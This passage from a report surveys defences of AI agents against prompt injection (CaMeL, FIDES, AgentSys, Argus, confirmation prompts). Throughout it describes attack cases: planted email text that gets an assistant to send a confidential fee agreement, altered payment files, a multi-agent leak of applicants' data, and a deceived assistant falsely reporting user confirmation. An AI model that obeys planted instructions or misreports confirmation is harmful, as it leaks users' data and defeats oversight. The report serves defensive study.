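Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers deletions and payments as well as theft. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and called the rule the best practical advice available. He then added a correction, pointing out that an agent with no private data can still cause harm if it reads untrusted input and can change things, a combination Meta's diagram had marked as safe. Restricting an agent to trusted recipients is not a complete answer either, since the invoices sent to financial controllers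 in October 2026 contained instructions for the agent to forward them to a colleague.

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) shows least privilege in a working program that connects AI assistants to Proton mailboxes. In one setting, the assistant can file, label and draft messages, but the program does not offer it the five tools that send mail. The developer reasons that a persuasive message might overcome a refusal but cannot supply a missing tool. When the user does allow sending, the program refuses any recipient whose address has appeared only in message bodies or attachments. This rule would have blocked mail to the outside address in the supplier's email, whatever the model's output. It still allows replies to people who have written in, and it does not control what those replies contain. Considus reports no tests, but a fixed rule in ordinary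 code is easier to check than a model's judgement.

### Six ways to build a restricted agent

Least privilege doesn't help much when a task needs all three abilities, as answering mail usually does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for such cases. All but the last follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

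| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside content | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
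| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the action chosen, but not the wording of the reply |

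Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own request, for instance when someone pastes in text from a malicious website.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered the plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and dual-LLM designs. They expected little loss of usefulness, because the choice and order of an assistant's steps should seldom depend on what strangers write. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) found some support for this when they sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planning model had to read the data before it could choose its next step. Only 5% of office tasks required this, compared with 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. However, if Ines tells her assistant to deal with whatever has come in, nearly every step depends on what the emails say.

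### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind presented in 2025, writes the plan as a program and also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains the mechanism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In an example invented for this report, Ines asks her assistant to send the tile supplier the floor plan requested in the supplier's last email. An attacker has planted text in that email naming the fee agreement as the document needed.

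1. The planning model receives Ines's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program to look up the supplier in her address book, fetch the latest email, find the name of the requested document, fetch that document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the address and the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the document's name. The planted text deceives this model, and it returns the name of the fee agreement.
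4. The interpreter fetches the fee agreement. It tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and anything computed from a value inherits the tags.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policy. The tag on the fee agreement names Ines and her client as readers, but not the supplier. The interpreter blocks the message or asks Ines.

The planted text could not have added a step to the program. If it had contained an instruction to search the mailbox or send a second email, the reading model would have had no tools to carry it out, and the planning model would never have seen it. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), when the plan is fixed, an injection can only make an answer wrong.

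A wrong answer can still be enough to steal a document. The CaMeL researchers found this gap in the dual LLM, which Willison had proposed in 2023. If a plan takes the recipient's address from meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the document without changing the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the two models protect against control-flow attacks, and the tags protect against data-flow attacks.

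The tags protect Ines only if somebody has written the right policy. If the policy had let her agent send any document to anyone in her address book, the message would have gone out, and the supplier would now have her client's fee agreement.

### Security paid for in unfinished tasks

CaMeL blocks attacks very well, but its effect on usefulness varies widely. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL reduced attack success from 31% to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 64% to 30%.

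In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in which each agent ran CaMeL, using five models that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the tests used only AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

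Peters-Gill and colleagues switched CaMeL's policies off, so they measured only the performance lost by planning in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also measured the loss from the policies, using AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on.

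The policies stopped very few attacks. Among the runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with policies off and none of 588 with them on. Most attacks failed even without the policies because the plan could not change, and in about two-thirds of cases the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. An attacker who knew this would concentrate on falsifying values, and policies would then matter much more than they did in these runs.

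Developers must also document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle that output before it has received any. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this as a modest, one-off job, but the agents did poorly without it.

### FIDES hides text until the agent needs it

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes instead of requiring a complete program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text and gives the planning model only a label, such as "email 1". The model can pass the label to another tool without reading the contents. If the model reads them, the software marks the whole context as untrusted and stops the model from using tools that could do serious harm.

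This is **information-flow control**, and its basic rule is short. If the software computes a value $y$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the people allowed to read it are

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n),$$

meaning only those allowed to read every input. Likewise, $y$ counts as trusted only if every input does. The rule prevents an agent from laundering a secret by rewording it, but it also makes the labels stricter with every step. If nine people each wrote to Ines privately, she is the only permitted reader of a summary of all nine messages. Her assistant couldn't send it to a business partner without an exception.

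Costa and colleagues reduce this problem by using narrow questions. Suppose the agent has to create a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. A separate model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so the developer can reasonably let the planning model read the answer. The separate model then extracts the date and names, and the software puts them into the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

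With GPT-4o, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks genuinely succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with them. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
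| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so FIDES's advantage is that it completes more tasks under the same policies. Travel tasks are the exception, because the policies let the agent use many travel tools even after it had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled the labels. With o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Much of the loss in banking is deliberate, since many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

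Only 5% of the office tasks required the planning model to read the data, yet FIDES's completion rate on office tasks was 16 percentage points lower than an unrestricted agent's. The design therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, and better models should close some of the rest.

### Isolated memory and the operating system

Because tool results stay in the context, the model processes an injected instruction again before every action. Wen and colleagues found that in undefended tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived in the first round and 6% when they arrived in the third. Their system, AgentSys, tries to keep such text out of the main agent's context:

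1. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which pieces of information it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. A temporary agent reads the tool's output in a separate context and returns only those fields. The software discards the rest.
3. If the temporary agent wants to send, delete or buy something, another model checks the request. It receives the user's task and a list of earlier tool calls, but none of the outside content.
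4. If the checker refuses, the software removes text that resembles an instruction and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The results come from AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |

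Isolation provides most of AgentSys's protection. AgentSys also completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the shorter context. The system needs an extra agent for each tool result, but the checker runs only for actions with side effects, so reading alone adds no checks.

AgentSys provides a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because its main agent reads returned fields, which can contain any text. The checker doesn't examine the main agent's own tool calls, so a deceptive field could still lead to a harmful action.

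Another approach restricts the agent through the operating system. Whatever tool an agent uses, it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or make a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a defence that works at this level on Linux. Argus derives permissions from the user's request alone. If the user asks the agent to fix a test in a project folder, Argus lets the agent change files there but holds an attempt to send data to an unknown address.

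Argus decides most cases immediately using fixed rules. For the rest, it pauses the operation while a language model judges whether the operation fits the user's request. A program that has read a password file can send data only to destinations the user named, unless the model approves. When Argus blocks an operation, it ends only the program that attempted it and lets the agent continue with the task.

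In tests with 126 attacks, Argus stopped between 61% and 100% of them, depending on the agent's model, averaging 74%. The agents kept between 96.8% and 98.4% of their usefulness. Argus provided much less protection than CaMeL does in AgentDojo, but users can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. The attacks also differed from those in AgentDojo, since the agents in the Argus tests ran real commands.

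Argus suits programming agents better than it suits Ines's assistant. If the assistant sends all her mail through one provider, the connection visible to the kernel goes to the same permitted server whether the message contains a delivery date or the fee agreement. Argus could protect the other files on her computer, but probably not the contents of her mailbox.

A simpler form of this protection is a sandbox, like the one in which Copilot runs programs. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw can run its tools in separate sandboxes, but only if the user turns this on. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is not a perfect boundary.

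### What a guarantee leaves out

Preventing an email from adding a tool call does not prevent it from giving the agent false information. If a thief sends a false invoice and Ines asks for a summary, CaMeL and FIDES will both let the false amount into the summary. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an email makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as the user asked. They treat attacks that only alter text as outside the scope of their policies.

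Payments are worse, because the false value becomes part of an action the user requested. Garby and colleagues tested their own system, Randori, on 1,296 attacked runs, and only two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill from the details in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The software could have refused to use any untrusted file, but then it could not have paid genuine bills from files either. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original tests.

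The tracking software can also contain mistakes, and Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL. It updates its tags only for the steps a program carries out, but a skipped step can also reveal a secret. If a program sends a message only when an account balance is high, the absence of a message reveals that the balance is not high. CaMeL also did not track the software that restarted failed programs, so repeated attempts could leak a secret one bit at a time. To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter and used a computer to check a proof that, roughly, changing a secret cannot change the likelihood of anything an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the data correctly and put checks on the right tools.

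Combining protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. One agent fetched the applications from a database containing a planted instruction, and the coordinator included the summary in its orders to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole text as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. When the team sent orders and data through separate channels, none of the attacks succeeded. This fix lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the maintenance tests.

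Even a fixed plan can also give the attacker control. When the user told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model once wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. This plan permitted almost any action. CaMeL's policies, when enabled, blocked the resulting attack.

### Asking the user

Most of these designs leave the decision to a person when the software can't make it. Ines knows things her assistant does not, such as whether she has agreed to share the fee agreement. If the assistant had shown her the recipient and the attachment before sending, she would very likely have stopped the theft.

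Confirmation works only if the user reads the request. Willison, Meta, Costa and colleagues, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues all warn that users who get constant requests start approving them automatically, but none of the four measured how often this happens. Willison's evidence is an anecdote about the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. The risk is plausible, so a developer who relies on confirmation should measure it by occasionally showing users a harmless test request that they ought to refuse.

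How often the software asks for approval probably matters a great deal. Suppose an assistant asks Ines to approve 30 actions a day over 250 working days, and three of the year's requests are malicious. She faces about 2,500 requests for each one she should refuse. If the software asks only about unfamiliar recipients, which come up twice a day, the figure falls to about 167. CaMeL's tags make this selection possible because the interpreter can let routine messages through and request approval only for values from doubtful sources.

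She also needs enough information to judge. A desktop window can show the whole message, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking a draft is much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can't see data hidden in invisible characters, and few office managers could evaluate a computer command. A question about paying the tile supplier is nearly useless if it gives only the supplier's name and an account number, because both look normal. Adding that the number came from yesterday's email and differs from the one used for the last six payments would help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from could support better questions like this.

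The confirmation question must also come from software the model can't override. In Considus' program, the assistant itself reports that the user has confirmed a message, and the developer admits that a thoroughly deceived assistant could report this falsely. He calls the check a speed bump and relies on the rule about recipients to limit the damage.

### When some risk is worth taking

People will stop using an assistant that refuses two-thirds of its work, or will switch off its policies. Garby and colleagues therefore let their planning model make exceptions. While writing the program, before reading any outside content, the model can declare a particular untrusted value acceptable for a particular purpose, such as using a bill from a file to make the payment the user requested. With exceptions, task completion rose from 62.5% to 75% for Qwen3.7-Plus and from 54% to 65% for MiMo-v2.5,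 and no attack succeeded against either. The two attacks that succeeded were against GPT-5.2, and both relied on such an exception.

This compromise works well for many tasks and is better than switching the policies off, because each exception is visible in the program and covers only one value. But the planning model chooses the exceptions, and it could exempt values that the policies should cover. A firm could limit this risk by forbidding exceptions for new bank details or for documents marked confidential.

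In principle, a firm should relax a restriction if the yearly benefit $B$ exceeds the added expected loss:

$$B > n \times \Delta p \times L,$$

where $n$ is the number of malicious messages that reach the agent in a year, $\Delta p$ the increase in each one's chance of success, and $L$ the loss from a success. Suppose Ines's firm receives 50 such messages, the exception adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, and a theft would cost €20,000. The expected loss is then €2,000 a year. An exception that saves an hour of work every week is probably worth that, but one that saves five minutes is not. The firm can estimate the benefit quite well, but it has to guess $n$ and $\Delta p$, and the loss of a client's trust may have no clear price.

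How much an agent should be allowed to do without confirmation will differ between tasks in the same inbox. An assistant can reasonably create a calendar entry from a stranger's email, because a mistaken entry does little harm and is easy to correct. A mistaken payment to a new account is costly and hard to reverse, so a two-minute phone call to the supplier is worthwhile before paying.
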